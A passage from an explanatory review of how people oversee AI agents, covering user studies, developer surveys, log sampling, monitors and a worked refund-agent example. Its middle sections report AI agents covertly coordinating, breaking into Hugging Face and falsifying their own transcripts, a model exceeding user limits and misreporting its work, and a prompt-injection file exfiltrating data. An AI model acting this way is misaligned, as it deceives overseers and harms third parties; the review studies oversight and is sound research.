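| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display helped them find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that they would otherwise have rejected.

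The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so their doubts helped show which answers to recheck. With the new display, that difference disappeared.

These samples are small. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers runs from almost zero to a very large effect, and the interval for the time saved when catching errors includes zero. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

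The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a tick. This made the agent's claims look as if somebody had verified them. A checklist based on an independent record might avoid this, but it still could not show whether the agent had missed a better source, a question several participants raised.

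### What developers say and what they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they supervise agents. Of those surveyed, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes themselves, 67.0% check its reasoning or logs, and 39.1% use another tool or agent to check its work. While 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, 62.6% had doubted an agent's account of what it was doing. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

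Among the 107 people who answered the detailed questions on permissions and oversight, 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information, while 57.9% want logs that last. These findings are compatible because a log can be useful after something has gone wrong, even if nobody reads it on an ordinary day.

All of these figures are self-reports from volunteers, who may describe the supervision they intend to do rather than what they actually do. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study which found that developers did not review code labelled as AI-written the way they said they did. In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Those were different people in a different setting, so the comparison only suggests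 a similar gap.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe in more detail how people cut checking short. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run, because most gave it small tasks that finished quickly, and it was easier to wait and review the result.

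Reviewing was hard too, because developers understood code less well when they had not written it. After each correction, they also felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They coped with several shortcuts:

- **Reading the plan instead of the work.** This saves a great deal of time, but an agent can depart from its plan or carry out a good plan badly.
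- **Treating passed tests as proof.** Tests are quick to check and catch many faults, but only faults that somebody thought to test for. Several developers acknowledged that this shortcut depends on the quality of the tests.
- **Skimming for anything odd.** A developer might look over the names of new functions and the agent's summary. This catches a function that obviously doesn't belong but can miss a wrong condition inside a plausible one.
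- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer delivered a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since exhaustive review would use up much of the time an agent saves. Most of the shortcuts make checking easier but also less likely to reveal an error. That can be sensible when mistakes matter little. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line that went into a larger shared system.

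Relying on the agent in areas developers don't know well is harder to defend, because they then trust it most where they are least able to notice a mistake. Calibrated trust would depend on how well the agent performs in those areas. Some developers gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

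Involving users in planning can prevent misunderstandings, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study in which it did not lead to appropriate trust. Users' attention can also fade within a single task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as the task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant produced. The study observed behaviour rather than relying on self-report, but four people is a very small sample.

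### Trust that comes from limits

Some practitioners trust an agent without seeing much of what it does. Three people interviewed by Salerno and colleagues pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment, because they rely on the sandbox. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in such an environment. One interviewee trusted the tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

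This position is coherent as long as the trust covers only what the sandbox blocks, not the quality of the work inside it. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed.

Control can also make people more willing to rely on a system for reasons unrelated to safety. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output. That can be reasonable if the adjustments correct the algorithm's errors, but people's willingness to use it doesn't show that the adjustments do so. Ting Yan's participants felt in control even when their protection was weak.

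### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of what people did, which avoids the weaknesses of self-report. It covers Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between the user's messages.

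Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead let the agent work, intervening when something goes wrong. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment, so the data are evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop looking.

Several other explanations also fit:

- **Harder work.** Experienced users may attempt more difficult tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility.
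- **Counting.** Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request. With automatic approval, the same person has to interrupt. The number of interruptions could therefore rise without any increase in supervision.
- **Product defaults.** Claude Code started new users with manual approval, so some of the shift may simply be people finding a setting they would have preferred from the start.
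- **Habit.** A user who has seen no disaster in 300 sessions may switch to automatic approval without having checked how good the work was.
- **Selection.** The figures for 750 sessions include only people who kept using the product. Those who had a bad experience, or disliked automatic approval, may have left.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 user interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions are therefore ordinary steering, and the data do not show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

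Some evidence suggests that greater reliance was justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and these users had unusual expertise and access to the people who built the tool.

Data from Anthropic's other customers suggest that people supervise complex work less closely. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The drop is understandable, since approving every step of a long task is impractical, but mistakes in complex tasks are also likely to be the hardest to find afterwards.

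A better test would follow the same users for months, plant known faults in some of the agent's work, and record whether experienced users catch more of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour, whereas Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Researchers would also need a new measure of willingness to delegate, because most new users now start in auto mode. Someone who never approves an action may not have made any decision to trust the agent.

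### People outside software

Most of this evidence comes from people who write software or work with people who do. Anthropic points out that code is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. In fields where checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it, people may be slower to move from approving an agent's steps to monitoring its work, or may supervise it in some other way.

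The older experiments used tasks that need no technical background, but participants judged single answers rather than supervising a long series of actions. Yan's study had people without a software background supervise a series of actions, but it lasted only minutes and tested permissions rather than records. Little is known about how such people use an agent's logs over several months.

How hard it is to check an agent's work also varies within one person's job. The clinic's receptionist can check a moved appointment by looking at the calendar. To check a summary of a referral letter, she would have to read the letter and know which medical details matter.

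## Oversight when there is too much activity to read

Checking one agent's work is slow, and a company may run hundreds of agents at once. If they produce 70,000 messages and a person spends 20 seconds on each, reading them all takes about 389 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. Reading a random 5% takes about 19 hours. If a reviewer samples a fraction $f$ of the actions, and $m$ actions are bad, her chance of sampling at least one bad action is

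$$1-(1-f)^m$$

A reviewer who reads a random 5% of the actions has a 40% chance of seeing at least one of ten bad ones. She would have to read 26% of the actions to raise that chance to 95%. If there is only one bad action, such as a single deleted database, reading 5% gives her a 5% chance of seeing it. Sampling therefore works much better for frequent faults than for rare ones.

The formula is correct only if each bad action has its own independent chance of landing in the sample. If the reviewer samples whole runs and all ten bad actions happened in the same run, her chance of catching one drops from 40% to 5%. The formula also requires that she recognise a bad action when she reads it. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of catching one is 22%. It could be close to zero for a violation like the one with the supplier invoices, where no single step looked wrong.

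### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

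OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A researcher from Redwood Research joined METR's team for the investigation.

OpenAI's timeline suggests that the volume of activity was only part of the problem, because people noticed some of it well before the break-in:

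| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on an earlier version of the board |
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert reveals that agents have taken control of the software store, and OpenAI takes it offline |
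| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | A third alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI thus took nine days from the start of the break-in, and 69 days from the first message, to make the connection. It did so after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The alert of 19 July was not about Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company had settled the question until they matched their separate records.

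Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. A more detailed log would not have fixed this, because responders had already found the board a week earlier.

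### What the records could settle

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received 1.2 million entries from the board, which made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with most of the files split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or very roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI.

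The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them reconstruct who started the board, how large joint projects grew on it, and when the agents turned to Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent read a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

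How much of the activity the transcripts covered depended heavily on how OpenAI selected them. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took random messages from the board, looked in the set for the agents that had written them, and found that most of the relevant agents were missing. OpenAI repeated this test on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

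METR learned only from the larger set that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls whose recorded command or output differs from what really happened. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read their transcripts, and they wanted to make cheating look legitimate. All the falsified calls METR found were small, obvious trials, but its search missed some that the team knew about, and METR could not rule out subtler ones.

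OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may mean different logs, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. Either way, an event log is reliable only if the agent cannot tamper with the system that runs its tool calls.

The two reports also differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to steal answers to the test, while METR concludes that its main purpose was to find out how the scorer worked. METR based this partly on the agents' chain of thought, which may not accurately reflect their reasoning. METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

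Even the final dataset lacked some activity, because agents also communicated elsewhere and some transcripts had gaps. METR estimates that it had slightly over 90% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July. It did not examine the incidents in May or what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

### Ordinary code gathers, a model judges

Investigators can spend weeks on one incident, but the user of a coding agent needs to know within minutes which of its decisions to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which leaves the sorting to ordinary code and the judgement to a language model. For an agent's log, it works as follows:

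1. Code cuts the log into small pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. Each piece keeps its original text, an identifier and its place in the log.
2. Code groups the pieces into behaviours, each of which combines what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded.
3. Code groups the behaviours by task and links related groups.
4. A language model, called the monitor, reads the result and names the decisions that the user should check, citing the evidence for each.

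The same log always produces the same graph, because the first three steps don't use a model. The method also works on a folder of code, but there the monitor chooses which files to inspect, so the selection depends partly on a model.

To test the method, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 examples:

- **SpecGAP** takes a software project and deletes several conditions from its written requirements, although the code still implements them. The monitor has to spot the behaviour that the remaining text does not specify, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
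- **SilentSwap** leaves the requirements alone but changes five behaviours in the code, in ways that the existing tests do not detect. For example, a score that should count only exact matches might now accept similar answers.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The monitor receives only the log from before the objection and has to identify the decision.

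Eight models took the tests, with and without the graph. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for three of them, first with direct access to the original material and then with the graph:

| What the monitor had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identify missing requirements | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.376 → 0.372 |
| SilentSwap: locate the changed code | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.262 → 0.492 |
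| SilentSwap: understand the change | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.125 → 0.155 |
| FeedbackTrace: name the disputed decision | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite relevant evidence | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.540 → 0.600 |

The graph helped most with finding evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at locating changed code but no better at understanding the change, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash became slightly worse at identifying missing requirements. In FeedbackTrace, the graph raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score for citing relevant evidence from 0.540 to 0.580, but the model's score for naming the decision fell from 0.513 to 0.508. So a monitor can find the right lines and still misjudge why they matter. No model scored above 0.518 for naming the decision, so a user who checked only what the monitor flagged would miss many decisions worth checking.

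Monitors also did worse on longer records. Without the graph, the monitor cited relevant evidence in 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions and 42% of the longest third, averaged over three models. The graph added about 11 percentage points in the longest third. But the average FeedbackTrace record was only about 54,000 tokens long, and many of METR's transcripts were dozens of times longer, so these results are weak evidence of whether the graph would have helped on those transcripts.

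Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to Codex for five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one task, the agent's checks of an online service had passed by reusing saved responses. The review found no live request in the records and flagged to the user that the connection was still untested. Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. These five illustrative cases don't show how often the review would help or raise a false alarm in ordinary use.

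### Why believe the summary?

Someone who reads a model's summary of a log has to trust the model that wrote it, and checking the summary with a second model means trusting that model too. V and colleagues compare this problem with the one in Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a well-known argument about compilers, which turn the code people write into programs that computers can run. Anyone who runs a program also relies on the compilers and other tools that produced it, most of which they can't inspect.

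METR's analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. An agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and an analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the concern.

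METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents doing the analysis produced well over 1,000 pages, too much for the team to check closely. The published report has 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR still thinks the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time it had.

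A reader always has to trust something, but links from a summary to its source events let her check a single claim without reading the whole log. METR's analysis agent traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to the likely author. But links help only if people open them and judge the evidence well. In the study of Magentic-UI, participants who could click through to the evidence accepted as many wrong answers as they did with the ordinary display. Links also can't reveal events that the summary left out.

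Spot checks can reveal omissions if they start from the raw record. If a reader checks 100 random claims in a summary and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, but she has learned nothing about what is missing. METR found the gaps in its first set of transcripts by working back from random messages on the board. The checking also has to be reliable. In that first test, METR's search traced only three of the 15 messages about the attack to their authors, and a more detailed search by OpenAI traced six.

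Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they have the same blind spots. Two copies of one model are probably closer to 10%. OpenAI estimates in retrospect that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Somebody would still have had to act on that alert, and the people who received the June alert let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

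False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 70,000 harmless messages, people would have 700 false alarms to investigate. At five minutes each, that would take 58 hours.

### Messages between agents

Agents also rely on one another's work. V and colleagues describe a software project in which six agents handle planning, requirements, design, coding, review and testing. Each uses what earlier agents produced, often without a person reading it first. If each agent had a 95% chance of doing its part correctly, and no later agent corrected earlier mistakes, the chance of a correct result would be $0.95^6$, or about 74%. Review and testing should raise that figure, but only by catching mistakes that the reviewing agents can recognise. A developer who approved the design without reading it closely still relies on the design agent when she later reads only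 the coding agent's code.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident took work from one another. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. METR thinks agents may have treated these assignments as instructions, although no person had issued them. If an agent's log records only "received task", a reader cannot tell whose authority the agent was acting on. The log needs to identify the original sender, much as labels in information-flow control trace data to its source.

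The messages were hard to read, even though they were mostly English words. Agents joined the words with underscores and used abbreviations they had developed on the board. METR's investigators first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

OpenAI trains its models to communicate through a dedicated collaboration tool when they have one, but these messages went through a service meant for installing software. A log of the collaboration tool would not have included them. People who oversee many agents therefore also need records of shared resources, such as file stores and databases, where one agent can leave something for another to find.

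### Shared log formats

A common format would make records from different agents easier to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, links the steps of a task into a trace, which records when each step happened and which step started it. Its conventions for AI give standard names to details such as the model and the tool used. With such records, an investigator could follow a task from a main agent to its sub-agents without writing new analysis code for each product. METR's transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and its team had to work out which agent had written each message.

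A record in a shared format can still be false or incomplete, and the format does not show an action's purpose. In a standard log, the messages on the board would probably have appeared as ordinary requests to a software store.

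## What safeguards cost in usefulness and what they make possible

Logs, limits and approval requests all have drawbacks. Somebody has to store and read the logs, approval requests interrupt people, and CaMeL's policy checks more than halved the number of completed tasks in some tests. But an agent that people are afraid to use doesn't help them either, so how much a safeguard reduces an agent's usefulness depends on what people would do with the agent without it.

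### Three views of what safeguards do

One view is that safeguards trade usefulness for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" for anything regarding safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) measured such a trade-off with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The study's guard skill warns agents about dangerous skills. When every agent had to load the guard first, safety improved substantially, but the agents rejected 22.5% of harmless skills. When agents could choose whether to load it, they rejected only 1.9% of harmless skills, but the guard gave little protection.

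Anthropic holds that limits on agents make wider use possible. According to its *How we contain Claude across products*, a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

The third view is that visible safeguards lead people to delegate more than they should. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, suggest that developers will put less effort into preventing an agent's mistakes if recovering from them becomes easy and reliable. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) raises a similar concern about users. Participants in its study of privacy agents were most attracted to features that reduced their effort and watched all their accounts, but those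 features could also lead them to stop paying attention. Both papers present this as a risk, not a measured effect.

### A refund agent in figures

An invented example shows when each view holds. A shop's agent reads refund requests, looks up the orders and pays the refunds the shop's policy allows. Each case it handles saves $4 of staff time. It gets 2% of cases wrong, and each uncaught error costs $300.

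Let $B$ be the saving on a case the agent handles, $s$ the share of cases that go to staff instead, $c$ the cost of reviewing a case, $p$ the error rate, $d$ the share of errors that review catches, and $L$ the loss from an uncaught error. The average gain per case is

$$V = (1-s)B - c - p(1-d)L$$

Without safeguards, the agent saves the shop $4,000 over 1,000 cases but makes 20 errors that cost $6,000. The shop could pay staff $1.50 a case to review every case, which would catch 70% of the errors. Or it could have its payment service refuse any refund above $50, which would cap the cost of an error at $50 and send 5% of cases to staff.

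| Design (dollars per case) | Staff time saved | Review cost | Loss from errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 4.00 | 0 | 6.00 | −2.00 |
| Staff review every case | 4.00 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| Hard limit, 5% of cases to staff | 3.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| Hard limit, 60% of cases to staff | 1.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The limit's figures are slightly pessimistic, because they assume that none of the agent's errors fall among the cases that go to staff.

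With these numbers, the second view is right. A sensible shop would not use the unguarded agent, so the gain comes from the limit. The limit does better than review because it loses no value on the 95% of cases it leaves alone.

The ranking depends on the shop, though. If it sells mostly furniture, the same limit might send 60% of cases to staff and reduce the gain to $0.60 a case, slightly less than with full review. If an error costs only $20, the unguarded agent gains $3.60 a case and full review reduces this to $2.38. The first view is then right, because full review costs the shop more than it saves.

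The value of review also depends on how carefully people do it. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's reviewers caught errors at that rate and still cost $1.50 a case, the shop would lose $2.68 a case, more than it would lose without reviewers. They would have to catch a quarter of the errors to cover their own cost, and 58% for the agent to break even.

### What the model leaves out

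Rare catastrophes are easy to miss in an average. Suppose the agent exposes the customer database in one case in 100,000, at a cost of $200,000. That adds $2 to the average cost of a case and reduces the gain from the refund limit to $0.80. The limit does nothing to prevent such an exposure, and a trial of 10,000 cases would have a 90% chance of finishing without one.

Errors may also come in clusters. An agent that misreads a new returns policy could get hundreds of cases wrong in a day, before anyone checks a sample. The model also includes only refunds that the shop should not have paid. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money, and a limit on payments does not help her.

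People also change their behaviour. Customers may learn that the agent pays claims under $50 without a person checking, and make more false ones. Staff may delegate more, and the model helps to distinguish sensible delegation from excessive delegation. Before the shop introduces the limit, reviewing a case prevents an average loss of $4.20. Afterwards, a review prevents an average loss of only $0.70 but costs $1.50, so the manager has good reason to stop reviewing every case.

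She has delegated too much only if the limit is weaker than she believes. If it applies to each payment instead of each order, the agent could pay six $50 refunds on one order. In the worst case, every error would again cost $300 with nobody reviewing, and the shop would lose $2.20 a case. But the limit would still do as well as full review even if 42% of errors escaped it.

### Fewer interruptions inside a sandbox

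Data from coding agents support the claim that limits can replace interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs something outside. At that rate, a session that would have had 50 prompts would have about eight, which might also reduce approval fatigue.

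Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports a smaller effect. Its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). Neither company's figure comes from a published controlled comparison, and a count of interruptions doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

A sandbox can also make an agent less useful. Haugland notes that ordinary steps in testing and building software often need unexpected permissions, which a crude sandbox would block. In Cursor's early tests, the agent kept retrying the same blocked command. Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible and sometimes suggest asking for permission. The agent then did significantly better on Cursor's internal tests, so uninformative error messages had caused some of the problems that seemed to come from the sandbox's restrictions.

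Limits can also make an agent harder to inspect. Anthropic runs code for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, inside a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. This isolation kept companies' security software from inspecting it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Limits that cover less than people think

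In one attack on Cowork, a malicious file contained instructions for the agent to upload other files from the user's folder. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, because the product needs them, and the attacker had supplied a key to their own Anthropic account. The files went to an approved address and still ended up with the attacker. Anthropic now blocks uploads that use any key other than the session's own.

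Users could easily assume from a setting's name that it protects more than it does. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, Claude Code's sandboxed shell tool restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other programs still run directly on the user's machine.

There is little evidence that such misunderstandings lead people to delegate too much. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, most practitioners were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled environment, but that willingness may be justified. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) provides some evidence against the third view. In 392 trials, participants rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to delegate fully, verify its help or reject it. Even when their trust was high, they chose to verify or reject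 in 79.3% of trials. But these were stated choices, and the study did not compare people who could see a safeguard with people who could not.

### When output outgrows review

The 70% catch rate in the refund example would be hard to maintain if the number of cases doubled. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

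Much of the checking moved to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Reviewers with too much to read are likely to approve changes without comment, but a careful reviewer may also have nothing to add. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review AI-written code, and most reported more pull requests and pressure from low-effort submissions by newcomers.

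Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults. The damage may also not have appeared yet, since these measures miss undiscovered faults. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no spending limits on AI tools.

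The company set its target in merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the loss of human review. A shop that counted only its agent's completed refunds would make the same mistake.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task, but had become worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes failed to accurately disclose what it had and had not done.

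This supports the first view, at least for behaviour that developers train into a model. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are deliberate. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the right balance is still hard to find. The published accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the trade-off was.

The trade-off may be smaller when the limit is outside the model. The refund shop could use a very persistent agent if the payment service reliably refused any refund above $50. But that limit would not stop the agent from falsely telling a customer that it had sent a refund. OpenAI held the model back even though Codex already had a sandbox and an automatic reviewer, which suggests that the company did not consider those protections sufficient.

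### Designing the refund agent

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. Before building anything, it can apply the $50 limit to last year's requests and count how many would have gone to staff. If 60% would have, the shop needs a different limit.

The payment service should enforce the $50 limit on the total refunded for each order, so the agent can't exceed it with several small refunds. Refunds should go only to the original payment method and never exceed what the customer paid. A daily limit slightly above a normal day's total would limit the loss from a cluster of errors. The agent should have no shell and be able to read only the order in question, which makes exposing the whole customer database much harder. Anthropic recommends matching isolation to what users can judge, and the shop's staff can assess a refund but probably not a shell command.

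The harness logs every order the agent opens and every refund it requests, with the amount and the result. The payment service keeps its own list. Ordinary code compares the two each night and reports any payment that appears in only one. The log also includes the agent's stated reason for each refund, labelled as the agent's own account. The shop should keep these records for longer than the period in which customers can dispute a payment.

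The payment service holds each refund for an hour so that staff can cancel it. When a case needs approval, the screen shows the order, the exact amount, the relevant line of the policy and the effect of approving. Displays organised around consequences may help people refuse unsafe requests. Bhatia and Neuman recommend separating whether an action obeys the rules, which code can determine, from whether it matches what the person wanted, which a system can only estimate. The screen could therefore show "within the limit: yes" beside "probably covered by the policy" instead of combining them into a single green tick.

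The agent can read orders, draft messages and pay small refunds without staff approval. Staff decide on anything above $50, every refusal, and any case where the customer's account conflicts with the order. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students who tried the agent OpenClaw wanted to set its autonomy separately for each type of action. They worried most about actions that were irreversible and visible to other people. The customer sees a refusal, and a later apology may not win her back. Sending all refusals to staff will raise the share of cases they handle above 5%, and the shop should include this in its estimate.

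Staff also need enough time to decide. At two minutes a case, 50 cases a day take an hour and 40 minutes. Without enough time, staff may have no real control over the outcome and be there merely to take the blame, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against.

A blocked action also needs a next step. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a non-refundable deposit on a flat and then passes the application to the letting agency's agent. That agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID, so a security monitor stops the process. This protects the user's data, but she loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate. When the refund limit blocks a payment, the harness should open a case for staff with the evidence attached and tell the customer when to expect an answer.

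### Testing the design

Some tests need no human participants. Testers can try to refund $51, make two $30 refunds on one order, or send the money to another card. They should also send these requests directly to the payment service to check that the limit holds even if the harness fails.

To test the people and the screen together, the shop can add planted cases, using test accounts so that a wrong approval pays nobody. Three measures are useful:

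- **Unsafe approvals** are the share of requests staff should refuse but approve. If they approve 5 of 50, the true rate is probably somewhere between 3% and 22%, so a small test can find a serious problem but can't prove that the design is safe.
- **Benign approvals** are the share of rightful refunds that staff approve. Without this measure, a screen that made people refuse everything would look perfect.
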